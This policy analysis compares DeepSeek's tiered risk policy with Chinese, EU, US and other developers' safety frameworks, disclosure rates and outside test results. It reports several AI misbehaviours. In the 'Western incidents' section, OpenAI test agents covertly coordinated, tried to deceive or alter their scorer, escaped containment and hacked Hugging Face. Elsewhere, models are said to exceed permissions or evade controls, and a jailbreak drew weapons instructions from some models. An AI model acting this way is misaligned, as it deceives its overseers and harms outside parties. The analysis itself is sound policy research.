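METR lists a Carnegie Endowment article on how the domestic commitments mirror those from Seoul. The two sets are similar on safety teams, testing and transparency. That similarity matters less when a model is dangerous, because a company could find in testing that the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon and still publish the weights without breaking a specific domestic promise.

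The domestic commitments may still have practical value, because a company with a safety team and regular tests can adopt thresholds more easily than one with neither. The domestic commitments also included DeepSeek, which had stayed out of the Seoul commitments and later wrote a much more specific policy.

### The framework from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also develops models, had already published a stricter text with Concordia AI in July 2025. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework covers risks such as cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

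In the framework, a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous capability, and a "red line" marks an intolerable risk. The developer can deploy a model below the yellow line as usual, with monitoring. If the model is between the two lines, the developer strengthens its protections and controls who has access. If the model crosses the red line, the developer suspends deployment, development or both.

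The framework is close to the Seoul commitments, including on the possibility of stopping development. But it is a proposal from two research organisations, and other Chinese developers don't have to use it.

The framework may have influenced DeepSeek. An AI-generated article on Sina Finance claims that DeepSeek drew on version 2.0. That is weak evidence, although the framework and DeepSeek's document cover similar risks and both use red lines.

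### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published a summary of its systemic risk management policy, 《DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要》, in the transparency centre on its website. The policy sets conditions for future models and does not withdraw existing ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it as a framework that can restrict the open release of weights.

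DeepSeek had apparently been testing for these dangers for some time. In September 2025, an unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the company had run internal evaluations of frontier risks (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*). The new policy adds public rules for acting on the results of such tests.

#### Four risk areas

DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek thinks AI makes it easier for malicious people to carry out cyber and biological attacks, for instance by helping them design weapons. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

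In promising to test for these dangers, DeepSeek goes beyond the Chinese filing tests, which cover none of the four.

The Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026) calls the policy a direct result of changed Chinese attitudes to AI, including the third edition of TC260's framework. The timing fits that explanation. But the four areas match the EU Code's list even more closely, except that the Code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, and DeepSeek uses the European term "systemic risk". The company may have had European regulators and customers in mind as well as Chinese ones, though the policy and the Code could both reflect the same international research.

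#### What DeepSeek tests

DeepSeek plans three kinds of evaluation, according to 凤凰网. They test what a model can do (capability), what it tends to do (propensity), and whether the company's protections work.

Yicai uses deception to illustrate the difference between the first two. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but is not inclined to from one that is both able and inclined. The distinction is useful for loss of control, where the model's own behaviour is part of the danger. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a user who wants help with an attack supplies the intention.

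DeepSeek also tests models without the safeguards of its online service. Downloaded weights don't include those safeguards, so testing the chatbot would be a poor way to measure the risk of releasing the weights. Yicai reports that every model DeepSeek intends to open must be tested in all four areas without them. ITHome mentions the requirement only for the middle of DeepSeek's three tiers, but Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), like Yicai, describes it as a general test for models being considered for download.

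This is a clear improvement on the Chinese content tests, but it may still underestimate the danger. The published accounts describe removing the service filters but not retraining the model so that it stops refusing requests, a step that a tougher test would include.

#### The three tiers

DeepSeek sorts each unreleased model into a tier by comparing it with other developers' models, both the strongest open-weight model and the frontier, meaning the best models available through controlled channels such as an API.

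The comparison is separate for each risk area, so a model could be L1 in biology and L3 in cyber offence. As Exame notes, a model can trail the leaders in general rankings and still have a worrying ability in one subject.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for release | Further conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment | None beyond the tests for all open-weight candidates |
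| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation and explicit approval | Ethics committee approval; DeepSeek considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis | Ethics committee approval and a documented safety margin |

In its red-line analysis, DeepSeek compares the risk that remains after it has applied its protections with the most risk it is willing to accept. At L3, the remaining risk must be below that limit by a sufficient margin, and DeepSeek must record this internally before it can publish the weights.

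According to 凤凰网, DeepSeek can respond to an unacceptable risk by pausing the release, using another version of the model or removing the dangerous capability. The last two options matter commercially because the company might still publish a less dangerous version. They also give staff a reason to report a problem early, while there is time to fix it.

Actualno quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an emerging international discussion. That is a fair description of the science, since there is no agreed measure of how much biological or cyber ability is too much. But it leaves the company considerable discretion, because two careful experts could disagree about whether the same test results put a model far enough below a red line.

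#### Hosting and publication as separate decisions

DeepSeek's policy does not automatically allow the company to publish a model's weights when it has permission to offer the model through its website or API. Exame quotes DeepSeek as saying that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often which channel to use and on what conditions.

The Chinese rules give priority to hosted chatbots, but DeepSeek's strictest condition applies to publishing a model. An L3 model might be acceptable on DeepSeek's own servers but too dangerous to publish.

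The policy also strongly favours openness. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek remains committed to open weights because they support research, innovation, transparency and society's defences. A developer with that preference may find it hard to conclude that a commercially important model should stay closed. But the policy would mean little from a company that never published weights.

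#### The ethics committee

DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee to oversee the policy. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to publish the weights of any model at L2 or L3.

Chinese ethics rules already require many AI organisations to have such a committee, but DeepSeek has given its committee a specific decision to make about catastrophic risk. The mix of teams should help the committee spot practical problems, but it also means that people who may want a successful product launch help decide whether to delay it. Outside experts take part only when DeepSeek considers it necessary, according to Yicai, so the policy offers less independence than a required external evaluation would.

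### When a rival's release changes the tier

DeepSeek's tiers are relative, so a model's tier can change when another company releases a new model. The following example is an inference from the tier definitions and uses invented scores on a single test of cyber ability.

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60, the best hosted model scores 80, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 70. The new model is stronger than anything the public can download but weaker than the frontier, so it is L2. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval.

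A week later, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 75. DeepSeek's model still scores 70, and a user could do as much damage with it as before. But it is now weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it is classified as L1. It still needs the ordinary safety assessment and the tests without service filters, but it no longer needs the red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

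The table adds a fixed threshold of 65 for comparison, along with a case from an earlier period when all models were weaker.

| Situation | Strongest open model | Best hosted model | DeepSeek's model | DeepSeek tier | Fixed threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 | Above |
| After the rival's release | 75 | 80 | 70 | L1 | Above |
| Earlier, weaker generation | 30 | 40 | 45 | L3 | Below |

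The relative system is looser than the fixed one in the second row and stricter in the third. DeepSeek gives its closest scrutiny to a model that leads a weak field, even if that model can do little harm.

#### The case for relative tiers

Relative tiers make sense if a release should be judged by how much danger it adds. An attacker who can already download a model with a score of 75 gains little from one with a score of 70. If DeepSeek kept the weaker model closed, it would lose users and influence without hindering the attacker much.

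They are also easier to apply. To set a fixed threshold, a developer has to know roughly where serious danger begins, and tests may not be good enough to show this. Comparing two models on the same test is simpler. The tiers also move with the technology, so the developer doesn't need to rewrite them every few months.

Comparing against hosted models is difficult in practice, though, because a rival's API may refuse to answer dangerous questions, so its score could understate what the underlying model can do. DeepSeek's own model would then look closer to the frontier than it is. That error would push it into a stricter tier but make the classification less reliable.

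#### The case for fixed thresholds

The argument about added danger depends on the stronger open model being a full substitute for the weaker one. It may not be, because a huge model needs expensive hardware and an attacker may prefer a smaller one that runs on a single machine. The published descriptions of DeepSeek's tiers compare ability and don't mention cost or ease of use.

If several developers used the same tiers, one careless release could also lower the requirements for all of them. Each would have less to check once a competitor had published stronger weights, even if the competitor had tested badly or not at all. They could all end up releasing models at a level of danger that none of them had decided was acceptable.

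The problem gets worse as the whole field improves. Suppose the strongest open model can already guide a novice through much of a biological attack. Any slightly weaker model would be L1 in that area, whereas a fixed threshold would still require its developer to treat it as dangerous.

Fixed thresholds also have weaknesses, because the developer normally chooses them and can later raise them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds a policy on updates in all 12 frameworks it compares, none of them Chinese. Some flexibility is sensible because early thresholds may be wrong, but it also lets a company move a limit that has become inconvenient. A company that holds back alone may lose customers while the same capability becomes available elsewhere.

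Western rules also sometimes compare one model with another. The EU Code, for example, exempts a model from external evaluation if it is at least similarly safe to an existing one. But DeepSeek's whole system of tiers depends on what other companies have released.

Relative tiers are useful for deciding which models to examine first, but using them to exempt a model from examination is risky. DeepSeek's red lines could provide the fixed limit that the tiers lack, provided the company does not move them whenever a rival releases a stronger model. The formal red-line analysis currently begins only at L2. Applying it to every open-weight candidate would remove much of the problem in the example.

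### Limits at other Chinese developers

Other Chinese companies have limited particular models, although their limits are less systematic than DeepSeek's policy. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models that they deliberately made less capable of helping with online attacks, according to Actualno.

Unlike a service filter, this change stays in the weights when someone downloads them, though a skilled user may be able to train some of the ability back. It can also make the model worse at defence, because finding a weakness to repair takes many of the same skills as finding one to attack.

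The companies may also have had a legal motive, since weakening these abilities makes a model less likely to fall under China's proposed export ban on AI with strong cyberattack abilities. This is an inference, and they may equally have been worried about misuse or their reputations.

Zhipu instead released GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release lets a developer watch how a smaller group uses a model before more people get it. DeepSeek's policy includes the same option for L2 models. Staging offers protection only until the weights are public, so it depends on what the developer learns before then and whether it is willing to stop the release.

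There is less evidence that Moonshot and ByteDance have binding internal limits. Neither signed the Seoul commitments, and neither had a framework on METR's list in December 2025. That list focuses on the Seoul signatories, so it could omit a policy from another company. If Moonshot had tiers like DeepSeek's, its open release of Kimi K3 could have required a red-line analysis in any area where the model led its open competitors.

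| Developer | Seoul signatory | Known promise or limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Public policy with three tiers and conditions on open weights |
| Zhipu | Yes | Staged release of GLM-5.3; no framework by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | Yes | No framework by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | Yes | No framework by December 2025 |
| Alibaba | No | Models with reduced offensive cyber abilities |
| Tencent | No | Models with reduced offensive cyber abilities |
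| Moonshot | No | No framework on METR's December 2025 list |
| ByteDance | No | No framework on METR's December 2025 list |

These limits seem to come mostly from the companies themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Officials may instead have lacked the test results to assess the risk. In either case, developers had to rely mainly on their own judgement when deciding whether to release a model openly.

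### DeepSeek and OpenAI compared

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, shows how a Western company deals with the same problem. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", and defines each by what a model can do. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That definition doesn't change if a competitor has already released a similar model.

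| | Seoul commitments | DeepSeek's policy | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Severe risks, without a fixed list | Cyber; chemical and biological; manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement |
| What leads to stricter treatment | Thresholds the company sets | Ability compared with other developers' models | Fixed descriptions of High and Critical capability |
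| Effect on release | No deployment if risk stays above the threshold | No open weights at L3 without a safety margin; no release if the risk is unacceptable | Safeguards required before deployment at High |
| Effect on development | No development if the company can't keep the risk below the threshold | Published conditions concentrate on release | Safeguards required during development at Critical |
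| Internal review | The company assigns responsibility | Ethics committee approves L2 and L3 weights | Safety group advises, and company leaders decide |

DeepSeek's policy is broader in one respect, since it covers large-scale manipulation, which is not one of the main categories in OpenAI's framework. DeepSeek also has a clearer rule for open weights, as one would expect, because it publishes its best models while OpenAI keeps its most capable ones on its own servers.

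OpenAI's framework goes further by requiring safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, since a model could be stolen or cause harm inside the company before release. DeepSeek describes its policy as covering a model's whole life, but the conditions in the published accounts mostly concern release. Western companies have also recently made decisions about models still in development. According to Yicai, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused internal training to meet safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first phase of training for its next model from November to January.

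The difference between fixed and relative limits is also smaller than it appears in the table. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would therefore have to decide to loosen its rules after a rival's release, whereas under DeepSeek's definition the release lowers the tier automatically.

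The two companies' legal positions differ much more. California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own published framework. OpenAI can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons. DeepSeek calls its policy an internal framework for evaluating and managing risk, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). Chinese law doesn't require the company to have these tiers or to follow them. If DeepSeek published an L3 model without a safety margin, the authorities might act under their general powers over security or exports, but breaking the policy would not in itself be an offence.

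Public promises can still influence a company. Customers, researchers and officials can now ask DeepSeek which tier a new model belongs to in each risk area, and they would notice if it refused to answer. Yicai is cautious about how much this will achieve, since safety promises may conflict with commercial interests in a very competitive market. DeepSeek also records the safety margin for an L3 model internally, so outsiders would have trouble judging how careful a decision to publish was.

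## Whether testing, disclosure and enforcement bear the promises out

DeepSeek's policy covers future models, so nobody can yet say whether the company will keep to it. There is more evidence about earlier Chinese models, from what their developers published, how the models did in outside tests, and what regulators punished.

### Published safety results for 857 Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. The count covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* carries a Reuters account of the results. The second and third rows of the table follow from those figures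 by subtraction.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, but only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Some news reports give nine models and others give 3.6 per cent. Both figures come from this count. Nine models had a result by launch, and 31 (3.6 per cent) had one at any time.

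A result counted only if it was for a named model and gave either a number or a substantive conclusion. It could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that the company had tested the model or trained it to be safe did not count. For example, according to the news site Arab48, DeepSeek says in a public document on its models and training that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this statement gives no result for any particular model.

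The definition is generous in that a test for toxic language counts as much as a test for help with a biological weapon. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding matters more than the 3.6 per cent figure for assessing the risk from catastrophic capabilities.

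The percentage is easy to misread because the 857 releases include 116 research models and many versions of the same product, and SemiAnalysis did not extend a result for a flagship model to its smaller versions. A company that released one model in five sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 20 per cent. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by percentage because the companies name and divide their releases differently.

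The count also does not measure how much companies test their models in private. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its system card, the document describing the model, did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company did not appear to have done any, but acknowledged that it might have kept the results to itself. That is plausible, since DeepSeek was reportedly already evaluating its models for frontier risks, but outsiders had no way to check.

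### The missing Western figure

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, and nobody appears to have applied its method to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches. They also release small and experimental models, so the share of all their releases with such documents would be lower than their record on flagship models suggests. The evidence therefore supports the claim that leading American companies publish more about their best models than Chinese developers do, but it does not establish how many times more.

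The difference in detail is large. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and the company's internal use of its models as well as its public products. Anthropic argues that severe, hidden misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company is less confident about its defences, and calls it only somewhat likely that they would limit catastrophic harm from such a model. It also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

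Anthropic wrote this assessment of itself, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test. But critics can identify and challenge the steps in its argument. Nothing in the SemiAnalysis count suggests that a Chinese developer has let outsiders do the same.

Some Western companies do badly too. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of reviewers gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. DeepSeek's grade came five months before its new policy. xAI failed even though it had already signed the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice.

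One reason for the Chinese silence may be that companies write their test reports for officials. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the tests companies must run and submit take many hours of staff time, the overwhelming majority of it spent on political and social content. Once a company has satisfied the regulator, it gains little by publishing the results. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the Shanghai AI conference in July, finds that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Several people in those conversations also argued that American restrictions on computing power can undermine safety. That is plausible if testing has to compete with training for scarce chips, but the argument also serves companies that want the restrictions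 lifted.

Besides what they publish, Western developers send regulators documents that the public never sees. Governments also differ in what they reveal. China publishes the number of questions and the pass marks for its content tests. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities.

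### Outside tests of Chinese models

Outsiders can test a model even if its developer publishes nothing, and open weights make this easier. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere, and compares them on cyber offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. For each area, Concordia calculates a risk index that combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards work, so a capable model can score as low risk if it reliably refuses harmful requests.

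*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports the first results, for the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31 per cent in cyber offence, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. The indices for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families peaked early, then fell in areas including cyber offence. So a Chinese organisation, using the same tests for everyone, found that the two American families were safer and that some Chinese developers were improving.

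Later results are mixed. Concordia AI reported that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. In its August update, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so that rise may not be comparable with the 2025 percentages.

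Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published test results, based on the framework of yellow and red lines that it wrote with Concordia. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated this assessment in February. An earlier version covered seven dangers:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
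- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between models

No model crossed a red line in that earlier round, though some were in the yellow zone. The laboratory chose the lines itself, and developers have released much stronger models since. Still, the work shows that Chinese researchers can test for catastrophic capabilities and publish the results, even though Chinese companies mostly don't.

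#### Differences between Chinese developers

Chinese models differ from one another at least as much as they differ from American ones. Holistic AI, which sells AI testing services, compared several models from 2025, and TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives the results.

| Model | Developer | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | Over 99% | 100% |
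| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | MiniMax | Over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | Moonshot | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |

MiniMax did as well as Anthropic although it had published no safety framework. Alibaba's two entries had very different scores for resisting jailbreaks. All four Chinese companies work under the same content rules at home, so those rules can't explain the spread in their results. Differences in training, model size and the effort each company put into safeguards are more likely causes.

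These are old models by the standards of late 2026, and the tests measured whether a model gave unsafe answers, not how much its answers would help an attacker. DeepSeek did worse in another comparison from the same period. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, found that V3.2 scored poorly in every area of the center's risk index except a test of harmful actions in text-based games, where it did moderately well. AI Safety Newsletter's *Trump’s preemption executive order* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked third safest, behind two Claude models, but scored 80 for answering hazardous virology questions, on a scale where lower is safer.

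The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, ran a more informal test in 2025. Its *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* says that within about five minutes, a simple jailbreak got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give accurate instructions for making weapons and drugs. OpenAI closed the group's accounts after a single prompt of this kind. The researchers also tested DeepSeek on the company's own website, where its extra safety controls were presumably running. The group asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI trails on such a basic problem.

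The filing tests use prepared questions, so a model can refuse nearly all of them and still comply when someone presents the same request as part of a story or under a false pretext.

Moonshot had a similar problem when researchers obtained dangerous help from its Kimi model. The company carried out a review, and on 29 October Concordia AI reported that Kimi was limiting help with cyber offence. This suggests that outside testing can change what a Chinese company does without a regulator's order. But the change did not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

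#### Testing by the Chinese state

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, runs its own safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies register to have their products tested. CAICT then issues certificates and publishes results. Participation is voluntary, so companies with the worst safeguards can stay away. Companies also don't need a certificate to release a frontier model.

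In 2026 CAICT, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers found that advanced models, including Chinese ones, sometimes exceeded their permissions or evaded controls. Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote about such findings for the state news agency Xinhua in October. She cautioned that in some tests the protections in public products are switched off, so the results don't directly show the risk in everyday use. A single test also can't show how a model will behave after it gets an update, new tools or wider permissions.

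Hu wrote that China has a foundation of safety assessments and standards, but still needs better methods for evaluating models during development and after deployment, and for evaluating high-risk autonomous abilities. She recommended stronger independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and warned against safety requirements that are not put into practice. Her institute is under one of the ministries that regulate AI, so her comments are good evidence that specialists inside the Chinese system see the same gap as its foreign critics.

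### What regulators have punished

Chinese regulators have affected developers most by delaying their model releases. According to Sheehan, companies held releases back for three to six months in 2023 while officials wrote the generative AI rules and worked through the first approvals, which were essentially licences. The procedure has since become more like registration, and Sheehan describes it as burdensome but "not a hard no on model releases".

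The CAC has also taken action against individual products, mostly over content, consent and missing paperwork. In June 2025 it said that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps, mini-programs and agents. Its targets included:

- apps that create fake nude pictures of real people
- tools that copy someone's face or voice without permission
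- public services that had not completed the required filing
- services that failed to label AI-generated content

These are real harms, and the number shows that the CAC can act on a large scale. But most of the targets were probably small apps rather than frontier developers.

There appears to be no published case in which the CAC punished a company because its model could help with a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or escape human control. The rules make this unsurprising, since a developer that never tested for these abilities has not broken any specific duty. Officials may also have raised such concerns with companies in private. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of how worried officials are, but it leaves Chinese developers with no precedent for expecting a penalty.

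The Western record is just as empty so far. As of early December 2026, neither the European AI Office nor California's attorney general appears to have announced a penalty under these rules. The Office had held its enforcement powers for four months, a short time for a European investigation. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, but California's enforcement is harder to judge because the state receives much of the important information in confidential summaries and incident reports. Officials could be pressing a company to change its practices without outsiders knowing.

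The most forceful action against a frontier model came from the US federal government, which has no frontier safety law. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, says President Trump's decision to take Anthropic's Claude Fable offline was the first intervention with a real global impact on a model provider. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, calls the resulting American system a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". The federal government acted quickly once it saw a cyber threat, and used none of the state laws written for catastrophic risk.

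Sheehan thinks Chinese officials would be better prepared than the Trump administration for a model with similar hacking abilities, because they already have a system for checking models before launch. He may be right about their administrative readiness. But until Beijing faces such a model from a Chinese developer, we can't know whether it would hold back a national champion over a dangerous capability as readily as it held back chatbots over content in 2023.

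### Western incidents in 2026

In July, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found that the agents had exchanged information through an unapproved message channel after running into difficult tasks. The agents worked together on ways to deceive or alter the program that scored them, and that effort led to the attack, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

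OpenAI isolated the models, paused some training, and strengthened its network isolation and monitoring. METR did not assess whether those measures work. Hiscott and colleagues report that Anthropic's agents also reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

The two companies had more detailed safety frameworks than any Chinese developer at the time, and SB 53 required them to follow those frameworks, but the attacks still happened. This doesn't show that the rules are useless, because SB 53 doesn't specify how to build a secure test environment, and nobody can count the incidents that the frameworks may have prevented.

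The Hugging Face attack better illustrates what the laws leave out. Unless someone was hurt, California would require a report only if the agents' deception had materially raised catastrophic risk. The EU rules don't cover pure research models, and China's don't cover internal use. A developer in any of the three places could therefore have an incident this serious and plausibly argue that it didn't have to report it to the regulator.

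Incident counts are also not enough to conclude that American models are more dangerous. The public knows the details of the July attack because it hit another company and OpenAI let outside investigators examine it. If a Chinese developer's agents caused a similar incident within the developer's own network, the developer would have no clear duty to tell anyone. The absence of a known comparable Chinese case may reflect better containment, less capable agents, fewer risky tests or less disclosure.

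### Weakened pledges

Western companies have also retreated from some of their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models, which was one of the strictest voluntary limits in the industry. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional pledge, and under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Because the new policy depends on what rivals do, it resembles DeepSeek's tiers more than the old one did.

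Anthropic made the change less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law lets companies revise their frameworks, so a developer that expects to need more freedom can rewrite its policy and then comply with the new version.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military applications of their models between 2024 and 2026.

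The Western system does make these retreats easier to see. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists the changes to its policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for help in developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers can compare the two versions and debate whether the company loosened its limits. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published no thresholds by December 2025, so outsiders could not have noticed if those companies had relaxed any internal ones.

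## Whether EU and US state rules bind Chinese developers directly

A Chinese developer can have duties under Western law even where Chinese law imposes none. The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. The three American state laws apply only above a threshold of training compute, and by current estimates no released Chinese model has reached it.

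### How the EU rules apply to a company in China

The AI Act covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are in the EU or outside it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, as part of a commercial activity. The company doesn't have to charge for the model, so releasing weights for free can count.

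The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials read this definition. In their view, a developer places a model on the market when it first does any of the following in the EU:

- uploads the weights to a public hub or repository for direct download
- offers the model through an API or a cloud service
- builds it into a chatbot website or a mobile app
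- copies it onto a customer's own servers
- uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU

A company that hosts a model for download doesn't become its provider, so if Moonshot uploads Kimi K3 to Hugging Face, Moonshot owes the provider's duties. China's Interim Measures, by contrast, don't clearly apply to such an upload.

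The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A Chinese developer could still argue in court that posting a file on an American website does not count as supplying it on the EU market.

### A developer that excludes the EU

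A developer can avoid these duties by keeping its model out of the EU, but the model can still enter through another company's product. Suppose a Chinese developer supplies a model to a software company in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany. Under the guidelines, the model is then on the EU market and the Chinese developer is normally its provider, even if that developer has never dealt with a European customer.

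If the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside products meant for the EU, the Singapore company becomes the provider instead and takes on the duties. Those duties would be hard to meet if the model posed systemic risk, because the company would have to assess a model it didn't train.

The guidelines set out this exception for models first supplied outside the EU. They don't specify whether a licence term would be enough to qualify if anyone in the EU can still download the weights from a public site.

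A company that alters a Chinese model usually doesn't become its provider. It does so only if the alteration used more than a third of the original training compute. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its main model on a base model from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere would be the provider of the modified model if its additional training used more than a third of Moonshot's training compute. Otherwise, Moonshot would remain the provider of the model inside Cursor for European users.

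### The authorised representative

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a model on the market. The text of Article 54, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a written mandate that empowers the representative to:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties
- keep the documentation available to officials for ten years after the model reaches the market
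- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance, on a reasoned request
- cooperate with officials in any action they take over the model

Officials can deal with the representative instead of the provider or alongside it. This gives them a contact in the EU when all of the developer's staff are in Hangzhou or Beijing.

The representative must resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. A representative could therefore be an important source of information about a Chinese developer. But the developer has to appoint the representative, and a company that intends to ignore the Act is unlikely to do so.

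### The open-source exemption

Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and the Act relieves them of some duties if the model poses no systemic risk.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Authorised representative | Exempt | Required |
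| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required |
| Notification and the Article 55 safety duties | Don't apply | Required |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model, and must also publish information about the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable.

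The developer also can't make people pay for access to the model. It may sell optional services alongside the free weights, so a paid API like DeepSeek's shouldn't by itself remove the exemption.

The exemption therefore helps developers of smaller models most. Once a model is classed as posing systemic risk, a Chinese developer that releases its weights openly has the same duties as an American company that keeps its weights secret. One of those duties, assessing and reducing risk throughout the model's life, is harder to perform once other people hold the weights.

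### Do Chinese models pass the EU compute threshold?

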